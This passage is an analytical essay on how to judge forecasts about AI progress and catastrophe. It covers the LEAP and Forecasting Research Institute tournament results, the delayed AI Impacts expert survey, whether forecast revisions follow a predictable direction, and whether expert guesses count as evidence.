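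Suppose progress is rapid, one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030, another gives 0.08%, and an observer trusts both equally. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, the observer should favour the second forecaster by only about 50.2 to 49.8, because the two gave that outcome similar chances, 99% and 99.92%. Waiting until 2100 barely helps. If the forecasts for that date had been 10% and 1%, the absence of a catastrophe would move the observer only to about 52 to 48.

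Extinction forecasts are also hard to evaluate, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. Someone who always says 0% will have a perfect record whenever anybody checks, even if the danger was real and humanity was lucky.

In the tournament, people who were accurate in the short run did not share a view of the long run. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. Participants' short-run accuracy so far gives no reason to prefer either figure.

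Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. In LEAP, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. But someone could be right about disasters of that size and still be wrong about whether AI could kill everyone.

### Surveys that are out of date when they appear

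AI Impacts published the 2023 results about three months after the survey, but took 21 months to publish those from the December 2024 round, which it still described as "coming soon" at the end of October 2025. Portfolio mentions the delay but does not treat the data as less significant because of it.

The survey records what researchers believed in December 2024. It is a poor guide to what they believe now, and as evidence about the future it leaves out everything they have learned since. Readers can't reliably update it by extrapolating, because the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has moved at very different rates. In the 14 months before the survey, it moved five years earlier. Another 21 months at that rate would have moved it from 2042 to about 2034. But between 2016 and 2022 it moved by only about a year, and at that rate it would hardly have changed.

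LEAP avoids much of this problem by surveying its members every month. Journalists could avoid some of it by giving the date of the survey and writing that researchers "expected" HLMI by 2042, rather than "expect" it.

### Learning or a predictable bias?

The date for HLMI has moved earlier in every round of ESPAI. If that pattern is predictable, readers could correct for it before the researchers do. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she expects to raise her probability of HLMI by 2040 from 40% to 50% next year, she already has a reason to raise it today. In symbols, today's probability should equal the expected value of tomorrow's:

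P(today) = E[P(tomorrow)]

Good forecasters can revise in the same direction several times if the news keeps surprising them in the same way. The HLMI date has been revised only three times, and if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. Most of the change came in a single year, when ChatGPT appeared, which is consistent with one large surprise. The first revision to the date for full automation of labour moved it more than 25 years further into the future, so a reader who assumed in 2016 that all such dates move earlier would have been wrong about this one for the next six years.

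LEAP's data are better for studying revisions, because the institute can ask the same people again. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP's members rated how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. After nine months, the superforecasters were about where the experts had started. But 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point, so people did not all react to the same news in the same way.

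The benchmark results suggest that forecasters have recently been too cautious about AI. But experts sometimes expect technology to advance faster than it does. In the same tournament, they predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. On the 2016 ESPAI milestones, shifting every forecast earlier would have made the score worse.

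People can also overcorrect. In December 2024, a writer at the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for the end of 2025 that somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. This was the reverse of the usual pattern, which the writer felt they had followed in earlier years. One person's results prove little, but they illustrate the risk of subtracting a fixed number of years from every forecast. It would be safer to take early dates more seriously without ruling out late ones.

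### Whether rough guesses are evidence

Some critics say that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting the future of AI. Katja Grace accepts much of this in AI Impacts' FAQ. She calls experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" and points out that they differ so widely that most individual experts must be fairly inaccurate, although the group's combined judgment could still be good. She gives two reasons for collecting the predictions anyway.

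Her first reason is that they refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The critics' objection doesn't weaken this argument, because a researcher's worry counts even if their forecast is a wild guess.

Grace's second reason is that society can't avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it is guessing at the size of the benefits and harms. Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision. That is plausible for forecasts about the next few years, since the tournament's participants clearly outperformed the public on short-run questions. There is no such evidence for forecasts of extinction. But the critics' argument that nobody has a technical basis for saying 10% applies equally to saying 0%, so it doesn't support people who are sure that AI is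 safe.

How much accuracy matters also depends on the decision. A commenter under Hanania's article on AI doom argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, aimed at making the risk far smaller. If so, a forecast could be wrong by a factor of eight without much changing what a government should do. Another commenter warns against treating low estimates as a reason not to regulate, because forecasters may have assumed that governments will step in. This would also make forecasts harder to score, since a warning that leads to effective precautions will look like a false alarm.

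Another proposal is to trust people based on their forecasting record rather than their field. The Bloomberg column that Insider.gr published in Greek describes the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys as the best effort its writer knows of, and notes that the institute collects measurable forecasts and tracks their accuracy. The case for this is strong for researchers' claims about the next few years, because they can be checked against what happens. The institute hopes to identify LEAP's most accurate forecasters and find out what they believe about other subjects.

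A good forecasting record may not carry over to a different kind of question. Superforecasters had the best records when the tournament began but still did worse than experts on AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a similar problem with AI forecasting systems. They now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but about a year before the article, the institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Decisions about AI depend on conditional questions, because a government needs to know how a law would change the risk.

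More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts' forecast will have been much closer, though they too thought it very unlikely.
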